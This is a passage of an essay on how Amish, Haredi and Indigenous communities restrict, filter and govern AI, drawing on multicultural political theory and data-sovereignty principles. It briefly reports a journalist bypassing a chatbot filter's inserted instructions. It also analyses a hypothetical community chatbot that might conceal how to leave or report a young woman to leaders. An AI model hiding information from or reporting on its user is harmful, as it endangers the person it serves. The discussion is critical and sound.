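Many rules distinguish owning a device from using it, so an Amish employee may work on a computer in an outsider's office but not keep one at home. Other rules lead communities to redesign the device. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left every day and needed a way to make calls. Ministers feared that private text messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The settlement developed the "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, cannot send texts or go online, and lets the whole crew hear every call.

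The ministers hoped that it would replace personal mobile phones. But in three years of fieldwork, Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone even though their church had a rule against it. She sees this more as flexibility that families and ministers negotiate in conversation than as hypocrisy. Ministers may also tolerate the phones because they cannot stop people from owning them.

The Amish have no common position on AI. About 2,600 churches decide separately, according to QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a repost of a New York Magazine article. Since the rules are mostly unwritten, a church could have banned chatbots without outsiders hearing of it. The article reports that the Wengerd family's church in Holmes County, Ohio, bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and internet access with a religious filter. It also reports that Daniel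 Wengerd, a minister there, used a chatbot to help write a Valentine to his wife.

Most reported AI use among the Amish is for business, such as emails and contracts. Harrison Dupré notes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that access is almost entirely restricted to the workplace. "When I go home, I'm riding a horse or feeding chickens," says John Wengerd, 19. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI, which would be under 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

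Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how a man named Lewis, who needed to research an excavating machine while away from a computer, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. His church had ruled on the kind of phone members could use, but nearly any phone can now reach a chatbot. Haredi rabbis soon faced the same gap in their own phone restrictions.

### Haredi rulings since 2023

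Haredi Jews have no central authority either. Many belong to Hasidic groups, each led by a *rebbe*, and a ruling by one group's rabbinical court does not bind the others. In 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the leaders originally wanted a total ban but had to settle for filters. Companies now sell "kosher" phones that filter the internet or have no browser. Schools help enforce the rules, and some have threatened to expel children whose parents use unfiltered phones. In Israel, according to Israel National News, a rabbis' committee also blocks telephone numbers, but the United States has no equivalent.

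The rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, was among the first to rule on AI. On 27 April 2023 it issued a letter prohibiting all use of AI, "even via phone", and calling the technology an "open internet without any filter". A rabbi's secretary confirmed the letter to the news site Shtetl. The letter had 16 signatories according to Shtetl's article *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023), and 17 according to Cooper's *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025). Cooper thinks the court saw AI as something like the internet rather than a new kind of tool, and therefore as already covered by its ban on unfiltered internet.

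Other leaders followed within weeks. Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology* lists the rebbe of Bobov and the heads of both branches of Satmar. That June, 25 prominent rabbis signed a ban on chatbots, which they said could introduce heresy, according to Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* (2023).

Later rules distinguish more carefully between users and uses. Israel National News reports that in 2025 a committee of the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim allowed adults to use AI for a short time to look up specific, necessary information. Teenagers may not use it, even with a parent present, but a parent may ask a question for them and pass on the answer after checking it. The committee also warned against asking about *halakha* (Jewish law), because the systems may invent sources.

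In February 2026 the rabbis of Gur prohibited any "dialogue" with AI, even for work. They still allow tools that only produce something, such as an image, under the supervision of the group's own centre. In their letter, quoted by Israel National News, they object to people finding "a new, available and convenient friend" in a machine. This objection would apply even to a chatbot that filtered out heresy and pornography or had perfectly Orthodox views.

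The rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026 also objected to AI because they believe the point of studying the Torah is the toil (*ameilut*). One leader told Keene that he wanted a man preparing a talk for the Sabbath meal to open the book and find his own question and answer. Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers* reports that the rabbis called for a day of prayer and fasting, and for phones and phone lines that block AI. In May the Satmar Rebbe told his followers to avoid any device that can reach AI, including kosher phones, and said that anyone who knows of a person with a connection to AI must report it to the institution's administration (Israel National News).

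Not all Haredim accept the bans on AI. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, writes that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood plan and argued that AI has kosher uses. In an informal 2025 American survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about halakha. The figures come from NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times of Israel report. They are probably too high for Haredim in general, since people who avoid AI are also harder to survey, but the bans probably haven't kept most people from using it.

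### Filtered chatbots

Days after the Skver ruling, Moishy Goldstein, a member of the Hasidic movement Chabad, released Kosher.Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model. He told The Jerusalem Post that it was for "mundane questions" and had a filter to block answers that opposed Torah values. Cooper found that it answered questions about halakha (Jewish law) despite a disclaimer. Cooper also lists three later products, Kosher AI, KosherGPT and RavGPT, but could not establish whether rabbis supervise them or what standard makes them kosher.

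Moshe Koppel, who heads the non-profit Dicta, created the chatbot Rav Dicta after Chabad representatives suggested one based on Jewish religious sources. It draws its answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is meant mainly for study and should not replace a living rabbi.

Some filter companies try to control a general model instead. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested one such filter at a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel. The company says it inserts instructions "directly into the AI engine itself", presumably in the prompt. Spiriton got round them in a few minutes. When Spiriton wrote as a religious student who thought he should join the army against his rabbis' advice, the reply was, "There are no moral exemptions when the nation is in danger". It presented this as clear religious law, although Haredi rabbis have long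 defended exemptions for full-time students. The reply may have reflected the norms of secular Israelis, or simply echoed a user who had already said that staying out felt immoral.

Two AI answers about homosexuality show what is at stake for a member who disagrees with the community. When The Jerusalem Post asked Kosher.Chat whether ultra-Orthodox communities have LGBTQ members, it replied that discussing this was "not appropriate" and repeated the prohibition. In Bnei Brak, Spiriton wrote as a yeshiva student who was attracted to men. The filtered model described the possible harm of conversion therapy, explained how to find support groups and encouraged him to rely less on the community. A gay student would learn from Kosher.Chat that he should not ask and from the general model Spiriton used that he should think more independently, but neither answer would help him work out whether he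 could live honestly in his community.

Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi whom Spiriton interviewed, objects even to a chatbot that sets out several rabbis' opinions, because people will choose the easiest. He would never give a questioner the opposing views and let him decide. The Muslim scholars in Qatar, however, wanted legitimate alternatives mentioned. Chuta is describing a rabbi whom a person has chosen to obey, and it is less obvious that a community may build the same obedience into software that everyone has to use.

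### A question about leaving

In a hypothetical case, Hannah is 19 and belongs to a strict religious community with its own chatbot, which its teachers made by fine-tuning a base model on answers they approved. Her parents have begun to arrange her marriage. She tells the chatbot that she is thinking of leaving, and asks what would happen to her and where she could live.

The builders have to decide in advance how the chatbot handles such a question. It could argue that she should stay, leave out the names of organisations that help people who leave, or report her to the community's leaders, as the Satmar Rebbe asked his followers to do with AI users. The community could also block every other chatbot on her phone to keep her from asking elsewhere.

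Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) draws a distinction that helps sort these choices. *External protections* shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, as when a people keeps control of its land or its language. *Internal restrictions* limit what the group's own members may question or change. Kymlicka defends many external protections and rejects internal restrictions on basic liberties. He argues that people need a culture to give them meaningful options but must also be free to judge and revise those options, so his argument does not support a group that stops its members from judging them.

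On this view, Te Hiku's refusal to hand recordings to a company is an external protection. Hannah's chatbot may speak for her community, much as a religious school does, but if it hid information from her or reported her, that would be an internal restriction. Kymlicka is cautious about states imposing liberal rules by force, even to end internal restrictions, particularly on national minorities that govern themselves.

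The main difficulty is that one measure can both protect a community from outsiders and restrict its own members. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. This protected the Amish from the state, but it also left their children with less education if they later wanted to leave. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had decided without hearing what most of the children wanted. Similarly, a community might block outside chatbots to keep its conversations away from an American company, or to keep Hannah from reading about other lives. Kymlicka could reply that the purpose matters, and the Haredi rulings state their purpose fairly openly. But the effect on Hannah is the same either way, so a community that only wants to keep its conversations from the company should give her another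 way to get the information.

Susan Moller Okin thought that Kymlicka's test missed too much. A community can let women vote and speak freely and still teach girls that a good daughter accepts the husband chosen for her. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Okin argues that many cultures are largely concerned with marriage, sex and the home, and that their rules on these matters give men control over women. A group's representatives are usually its older men, so group rights tend to strengthen those men's power.

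Even if Hannah's chatbot hides nothing and reports nobody, every answer will reflect the same view if its teachers' examples all present early marriage as natural and a daughter's doubts as nerves. Chuta told Spiriton about a man whose wife had not spoken to him for four months because she confided in an AI model. "She doesn't need me," the man complained. Chuta saw this as harm to a marriage, but Okin would probably have wanted to know what the wife was saying and why she had nobody else to tell.

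Azizah al-Hibri, a legal scholar who replied to Okin in the same book, objects that Okin judges other women's religions from outside. Muslim women, she argues, can challenge patriarchal readings from within their own tradition and do not need Western feminists to tell them that the tradition oppresses them. Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to take the decision away from these women, but a much weaker defence of leaders who never ask them. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take part when a group negotiates its rights. For a community's language model, that would mean having young women write and mark some of the training answers on marriage, without their elders seeing who marked what.

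### Whether the freedom to leave is enough

Chandran Kukathas would give the community much more freedom. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he treats cultural groups as associations that people may form and live in as their consciences require. He thinks the state should neither grant these groups special rights nor make them liberal. A member's protection is the freedom to leave. Hannah's community could therefore build a chatbot that argues for staying and will not discuss anything else, as long as nobody stops her from leaving.

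Amish baptism fits this description fairly well. People join the church as adults by taking a vow, and those who leave before baptism have broken no vow and do not normally face formal shunning. But Ems found that shunning can be devastating for those who are excommunicated.

Okin replied in a later article that girls often have the least realistic chance of leaving. They may have less schooling, marry earlier and grow up believing that they could not manage alone. Spiriton's interview with Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a closed Hasidic community about a year earlier, illustrates this. Malki grew up thinking of the organisations that help people who leave as monsters, and did not dare to contact them until a year after she had left. Her parents were trying to marry her off quickly when she began using AI. She asked it about jobs, the psychological effects of a large family, and how to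 tell her parents. Hers is a single account, but it describes someone who was formally free to leave and did not know how until she learned from a general-purpose model.

Kukathas replies that a choice can be free even when it requires sacrifice. He also fears letting the state decide when leaving is easy enough, because it could use that power to make every minority resemble the majority. This fear is reasonable, but it concerns government power, and a community can decide for itself to print a telephone number. If only the freedom to leave justifies the chatbot's one-sidedness, the chatbot should at least not hide how to leave. Reporting Hannah would be worse than hiding this information, because her parents might then move the wedding earlier.

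Ayelet Shachar argues that someone in Hannah's position should not have to choose between her rights and her people. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she proposes that the state and the group share authority over a disputed area. A religious community might decide who counts as married in its eyes, while the state decides how a divorcing couple divides property. If one authority fails a member, she can turn to the other at points fixed in advance. Shachar hopes that leaders who risk losing members this way will reform their rules.

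For Hannah's chatbot, this might mean that the community's model explains what the tradition teaches about marriage, while an outside service answers questions about housing, the age of consent and protection from violence. The community could not edit those answers, and the chatbot would have to offer the outside service whenever a user mentioned leaving or being forced.

Shachar's scheme leaves all the work to Hannah, who has to know that the other service exists and dare to use it in a house where someone may look at her phone. The subjects also overlap, because she wants to know whether she can refuse this man and still be her mother's daughter, which is partly a legal question and partly a religious one. The outside service would probably run on a general model, which might nudge her to leave, as the one in Bnei Brak did. Still, none of the other schemes would give Hannah dependable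 help while she stays, and the outside service could have staff who know her community answer her instead of a chatbot.

### Whether anyone should preserve a culture

The argument so far depends on the claim that a community may try to secure its own future. Charles Taylor defends this claim in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), using the example of Quebec. Many French-speaking Quebecers want their great-grandchildren to speak French, not just to be able to speak it themselves, so Quebec's language laws kept the children of French speakers and immigrants out of publicly funded English schools. Taylor argues that a society can pursue such a goal and remain liberal if it respects those who don't share it and protects fundamental rights. He distinguishes these rights from lesser freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, which a government may limit for a good reason.

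Taylor's argument could justify much of what Hannah's community does to secure another generation of members, including raising her in the tradition and giving her a chatbot that answers from within it. It could not justify stopping her from leaving, because Taylor counts freedom of religion among the fundamental rights.

Jürgen Habermas replied in *Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State* (1994) that cultures cannot be conserved like endangered species, because a tradition continues only if the people who grow up in it find it worth continuing. They can do that only if they are able to reject it. A state can make this choice possible, but guaranteeing a culture's survival would take away its members' freedom to make it. If Hannah stays because her chatbot never told her she could leave, her community has kept her without winning her agreement.

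The Lakewood rabbis would accept little else in Habermas, but they agree that each generation has to make the tradition its own. A young man who reads out a Torah talk written by a machine has not done this, so even a perfectly faithful chatbot would not satisfy them. The kola nut case involves a similar worry, that the grandson no longer needs to ask his grandfather.

Taylor's side has a good answer to Habermas. Languages often die without anyone rejecting them. Parents sensibly choose the language that will get their children jobs, and after two generations there is nobody left to speak the other language with. A speech recogniser or a school that makes it easier to keep speaking Māori preserves a choice people would otherwise lose. Habermas's objection is much stronger against a chatbot that hides the alternatives than against one that makes a threatened language usable.

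Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a single culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he grants Kymlicka that choices get their meaning from stories and roles that a culture supplies, but denies that these must all come from the same culture. He describes a person in San Francisco who eats Chinese food and listens to Verdi, sung by a Māori soprano, on Japanese equipment, and argues that such a life is neither empty nor confused. Waldron adds that cultures have always changed by borrowing, so people who try to keep one pure may be trying to preserve something that never existed. The Wengerds' combination of a buggy and an AI-assisted Valentine fits his account.

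He would probably object to treating Hannah's question as a choice between staying and leaving. She might keep the Sabbath and the songs, marry later and train as a nurse. The community's chatbot is unlikely to suggest this, since its teachers may see partial observance as a step towards giving up observance altogether. A general model trained to favour independence may not suggest it either. A better answer would describe people who have lived partly inside such communities, if any were willing to write about it.

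Kymlicka replies that Waldron's San Franciscan still lives in one culture, the English-speaking society of the United States, which has absorbed food and music from elsewhere. He can enjoy the Māori soprano without doing anything to keep the Māori language alive. But someone has to speak the language at home and teach it to children, or there will be nothing to borrow. Hannah's mixed life also depends on people who did not choose one, because she can come home for the Sabbath in ten years only if someone there still keeps it.

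## Who controls a community's model

Hannah's teachers chose the answers that her chatbot learned from, but someone else made the base model and set the terms for using it. Control of a model consists of at least six powers, which cover its data, weights (the file of trained parameters), permitted uses, updates, evaluation and shutdown. Different people can hold each power. The table shows who holds them in four of the earlier cases.

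| Power | Te Hiku's speech recogniser | Nheengatu writing assistant | Magisterium AI | Fanar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Speakers own their recordings, Te Hiku manages them | The project, which used published books; villages would own anything new | Longbeard | HBKU |
| Weights | Te Hiku | IBM | Google and OpenAI | HBKU, building on Google's |
| Permitted uses | Te Hiku | Speakers, according to the project | Longbeard, within its suppliers' terms | HBKU, within Google's terms |
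| Updates | Te Hiku, whose language specialists can block a release | IBM; local teachers correct the dictionary | Longbeard for the library, its suppliers for the models | HBKU |
| Evaluation | Te Hiku | The researchers | Longbeard | HBKU |
| Shutdown | Te Hiku | Presumably the villages for their classrooms, IBM for the service | Longbeard or a supplier | HBKU |

Te Hiku, which belongs to five iwi, holds nearly all of these powers, although the government could end much of the work by not renewing Te Hiku's grant. The Catholic Church holds none of them over Magisterium AI, even though only the Church has the authority to settle Catholic teaching.

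Evaluation is probably the easiest power for a community to take over, because a test only needs good questions and people who know the answers. In all four cases, though, the builders mostly evaluate their own work. Who can shut a model down depends on where it runs. The Waikato dialect voice works offline on an ordinary computer, so if Keegan passes it to the three iwi as he hopes, they could keep it running or switch it off without anyone's permission.

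### Consent, Article 31, CARE and OCAP

*Free, prior and informed consent* means that outsiders must ask a people before doing something that affects it, and must accept a refusal. Consent is free if nobody makes funding depend on it, prior if developers ask before they collect anything, and informed if people know what the model is for and what could go wrong. IBM's team admitted that it did not have prior consent for its first experiment, on 51 Brazilian languages. In Tenondé Porã, the researchers came by invitation and stopped when the community asked them to. Before agreeing, people should also know that withdrawing consent later has limited effect, because a finished model keeps what it learned, as the dispute over Whisper showed.

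Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) states that these peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and the intellectual property in them. This goes further than copyright, which expires and often belongs to whoever made a recording. *How AI can help Indigenous language revitalization* (Maracle, 2024) mentions a dispute between the Standing Rock Sioux and a corporation that had copyrighted their language materials. But Article 31 calls on states, not companies, to protect these rights, and the Declaration is not a treaty. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to bringing its own laws into line with the Declaration.

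The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-labelled archive of recordings that anyone can download follows the FAIR principles well and is ideal for a company to train a model on. Under CARE, the people who run the archive would also have to let the speakers' community decide who uses it and show that the community benefits.

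According to *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink* (Feakins, 2026), First Nations in Canada developed OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, and can see it wherever it is. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three much easier to enforce.

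Kwak'wala, a language of Vancouver Island and the nearby coast, shows what happens when a community does not hold its own records. Between 1898 and 1931 George Hunt, a Tlingit-English ethnologist, and the anthropologist Franz Boas filled 30 volumes with notes on the language and its speakers. The manuscripts were kept on the other side of the continent for about a century, and Columbia University in New York did not pay to scan them until 2023. Daisy Rosenblum, a linguist at the University of British Columbia, told Feakins that a useful language model needs about 7,000 pages of machine-readable text. Kwak'wala is unusually well supplied, because the manuscripts would provide about 8,500 such pages once software can read the handwriting.

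A community that has enough text must still decide who may use it. Families pass down Kwak'wala stories, and a family may not want its story used as training data even if its nation agrees. Under OCAP, the community is the owner, so the nation would need its own way to resolve such a disagreement. Young people and dissenters also need a say in that process.

Owning data also does not give a people power over someone else's product. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) defines Indigenous data broadly enough to include anything collected from Indigenous territories. In 2023 iNaturalist, a non-profit whose app identifies plants and animals, asked Sara Child of the Kwakiutl Nation for a list of Kwak'wala plant names. She compiled it, but the organisation then told her it could not upload the data.

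### First Languages AI Reality

Child has also worked with First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a project founded by Michael Running Wolf and Caroline Running Wolf. Michael is a Northern Cheyenne engineer who used to work on Amazon's Alexa, and Caroline is a citizen of the Crow Nation. They want a quick way to make speech recognisers for languages with very few recordings. *First Languages AI Reality*, from Mila, the Montreal AI institute where the project developed, puts the usual requirement at hundreds of hours of audio. Some languages have barely a dozen first-language speakers left, most of them old, who cannot record that much.

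FLAIR works with four peoples: the Gwich'in in Canada's Northwest Territories, the Kwakwaka'wakw, the Makah in Washington State and the Yawanawá in the Brazilian Amazon. Michael Running Wolf told Feakins that FLAIR doesn't recruit and that all four approached it.

Community members and language experts first write a course curriculum. The community then prepares recordings with matching text, and FLAIR trains a model on them. For Makah and Kwak'wala, the team chose 500 phrases with the communities and trained a model to recognise them. Students learn the phrases in class and practise them at home with the software. This is much easier than general transcription, because the model only has to identify which of 500 known phrases was spoken. Such a model would be little use for transcribing an elder's story, especially in a language that can express a whole sentence in one word.

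FLAIR's published results are limited. Maracle reports the 500-phrase model but gives no accuracy figure, and *Reclaiming Indigenous Voices*, a 2023 conference abstract, describes an app for collecting recordings. A virtual canoe journey in Kwak'wala was still unfinished in July 2026. In late October, the SFU News article *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) described speech recognition as a later stage of the work. FLAIR has shown that communities want such tools, but it has not yet shown that its method needs much less data.

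By then the project was based at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia, in its Digital Democracies Institute and supercomputing centre. In its national AI strategy, released in June, Canada also promised to support FLAIR and other Indigenous-led projects. The move to SFU brings computing power, but it also makes the contracts more important, because a community would own its recordings without possessing them if they were stored only on the university's computers. Michael Running Wolf told Maracle that FLAIR was working with lawyers to ensure that any data stays with the community.

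The contracts should also cover the weights. Mila promises that FLAIR will share its tools as open source. That is compatible with keeping recordings private if "tools" means only the training code. But a trained recogniser's weights are learned from the recordings, and anyone who downloaded them could use them without the community's permission.

Other Canadian projects divide control differently. For *Developing multilingual speech synthesis system for Ojibwe, Mi'kmaq, and Maliseet* (2025), speakers recorded themselves at home with full control over the process, reading texts that community members had chosen. This gives them a strong say over the data but not necessarily over the finished voice. Cabin Radio's *Can AI be a tool for Indigenous language revitalization?* describes a National Research Council project on synthetic voices in which communities keep both their data and the technology.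 The state still had considerable power over what survived, because the wider programme's funding ran out in 2020, although some of its projects continued.

The government of Nunavut, a territory where most people are Inuit, gave Microsoft many public documents so that the company could add Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun to its translation app. Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) reports that the government hired Inuktitut speakers to check the results. People can now use the translations in health care, at work and within families. However, some Northerners who work in AI see handing government data to a large technology company as an obvious drawback.

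### Ten questions for a technology company

In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports First Nations languages in British Columbia, published ten questions for communities to ask technology companies. The questions accompany *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, which the council wrote with the Endangered Languages Project, an American non-profit, and Aidan Pine of the National Research Council. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku was among the contributors.

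Several questions concern consent and data. The company should explain what it intends to build, how it obtains consent before and after building it, and where its training data came from. It should also say how it treats texts in the public domain, which anyone may legally use but which a people may still regard as its own. Another question is whether the company's policies match the OCAP, CARE and FAIR principles.

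According to Pine and his co-authors, Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, which distributes audio Bibles. The scraping apparently broke that organisation's terms. Meta then released the models without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. The authors report that it consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers beforehand.

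The most demanding questions concern evaluation. A company should say who checks a model before release, and how it knows that the speakers it consults have the authority to share what belongs to their community. A fluent speaker may be able to correct the grammar of a prayer but have no right to share it. The company should also explain who weighs the risks, how it keeps poor models off the market, and how it responds to objections. These safeguards matter more for a language with few speakers, because learners have fewer people to correct the errors they pick up from a machine. Pine and his co-authors cite vocabulary books for Indigenous languages, sold through Amazon, that are full of false information and credited to authors who don't exist.

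The remaining questions are about how the company works with communities over the long term, whether it pays them adequately and shares the benefits, and what it has done for Indigenous languages so far.

Microsoft's BYOL project would do well on the questions about data and testing but badly on those about consent, since its paper names no Māori partner. A community can use the questions to turn down a poor partner if the company needs something from the community. Neither the questions nor Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License can stop a company that scrapes the web without asking. The authors therefore advise communities to publish terms of use, block scrapers and consider keeping some material offline.

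They also want community collaborators to own data and models "entirely". A small speech model trained from scratch could meet this standard, but a chat model built on Google's Gemma could not, because Google owns the base model. The ten questions don't cover whose base model a product uses or what the community would have left if the company withdrew it, so a community should add questions about both.

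### UNESCO's data commons and Microsoft's part in it

In October 2026 UNESCO proposed that communities govern their language data through *data commons*, in which a community decides together who may use its data and on what terms, and receives a share of the benefits. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the proposal, which came out of a meeting that UNESCO convened in New York on 22 September with Microsoft and The GovLab, an American governance research group. The participants wanted Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design.

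Suppose three villages put their recordings into a commons. Their joint council could let a school use them for free, charge a company that makes a dictation app, and refuse anyone who wants to clone a voice. The villages would need to agree on who sits on the council, how it votes and whether one village can withdraw its recordings. *Sunaŵi*, an online guide that grew out of a June 2026 workshop on endangered languages, warns that communities' goals vary too widely for one set of rules to suit them all.

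The three organisations also run an incubator to help communities design such arrangements. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led teams. An international panel of Indigenous experts reviews the applications. The teams finish with a proposal to show possible funders, so the incubator itself does not create a commons. A related competition in 2025 drew more than 175 entries, many on Indigenous languages, so most applicants will probably have to look elsewhere for help.

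AIthropology Lab objects that Microsoft helped to convene a discussion in which communities were supposed to set the terms for companies. Microsoft makes language models and benefits when well-organised text in more languages becomes available. It can influence the outcome without dictating anything, because participants in a meeting it convenes are more likely to discuss how communities can share data responsibly than whether they should refuse to share it.

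There is also a good case for such partnerships. Nunavut's residents have a translator that their government would have struggled to build alone, and Google's money for the Waikato voice came without conditions. At the incubator, Indigenous experts review the applications, which limits Microsoft's influence over who takes part. Even if a community refuses all corporate help, companies may use whatever text is already online.

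The record of each partnership matters more than what is said about it. Microsoft quotes one of its executives saying "we make sure Indigenous communities take the lead", and lists Māori among its language projects. The BYOL paper is hard to reconcile with the executive's claim. A reasonable condition would be that Microsoft apply the rules of a data commons to its own models, including a right for communities to block a release.

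### What stays with the maker of the base model

Even a community with a perfect data agreement usually controls only the last stages of training. LoRA, the cheap method that the Waikato team used, makes this especially clear. It leaves each large table of parameters in the base model, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. When the model runs, it uses

W(adapted) = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical setting, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The community can own B and A outright, but they are useless without W and will not work with a different base model.

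The company that makes W can restrict the community in two ways. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can change or retire it, and retiring it normally also removes the versions that customers have fine-tuned there. If the community has downloaded the model, nobody can take the file away, but the licence still applies.

The licences of base models differ a great deal. Google's terms for Gemma 3, the base of Fanar-27B and Microsoft's Māori model, list prohibited uses and require anyone who shares an adapted model to pass the restrictions on. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete both the original and the adapted model. The prohibited uses include unlicensed medical practice, so a people that wanted a model to pass on its knowledge of healing plants would have to consider how Google might interpret that rule. Meta's NLLB-200,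 on which researchers trained a Guarani Mbya translator, is for non-commercial use only, so a village could not sell translations made with it. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and has few conditions.

No licence gives the community a say in the model's pretraining. The community cannot remove a sacred text that the company scraped, or change which habits of judgement the model learned first.

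### Open weights, training from scratch and shared infrastructure

A community that downloads an open model under an irrevocable licence is mostly protected if the company later withdraws the model. It can also keep its adapted weights private under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which does not require users to publish their changes. However, the downloaded model will become outdated, and the community still depends on companies to release new ones.

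The recordings, expert answers and test questions are therefore worth more in the long run than the tuned weights. A community that keeps this material can use it to adapt and test the next base model, much as Longbeard has kept its library while changing models.

Some open models also come with their training data. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes a Swiss model whose developers published the data and methods along with the weights. Current AI, a public-interest partnership, built a chatbot on it in seven weeks. A community can at least search Apertus's training data for its own stories, which is impossible with Gemma or Qwen. The developers also left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling. That is better than ignoring the owners' wishes, but it falls short of prior consent because communities have to object to keep their material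 out.

Training from scratch gives a community the most control, but it suits speech recognisers like Te Hiku's much better than chat models. Even Longbeard needs outside data to train a chat model. A community that trains its own chat model on other people's text may control the weights but still inherit many of the norms it wanted to avoid.

Several peoples could instead share the cost. Michael Running Wolf suggested to Herrera Carbajal of the Indigenous news outlet ICT that tribes form a co-operative or data trust with a legal duty to protect their data. Such a body could also own computers, employ engineers and negotiate with companies for all its members. On a larger scale, Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, an open model that includes Mapuche, Quechua and Guaraní. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the centre's general manager, who estimates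 that the work will take at least a decade. A model for a whole continent would leave each small people with little influence, much as the Indian models do.

A trust of a few related peoples seems more promising. Makah and Kwak'wala belong to the same language family, so training a recogniser on recordings of one might help it recognise the other. But if the Makah later withdrew their recordings, the trust would have to retrain the shared model, which might then recognise Kwak'wala less well. The members could reduce this risk by training the shared model only on recordings that everyone agrees to leave in permanently, and using the rest to train a separate LoRA file for each people. A nation that left could then take its own file and recordings without the others having to retrain the shared model.
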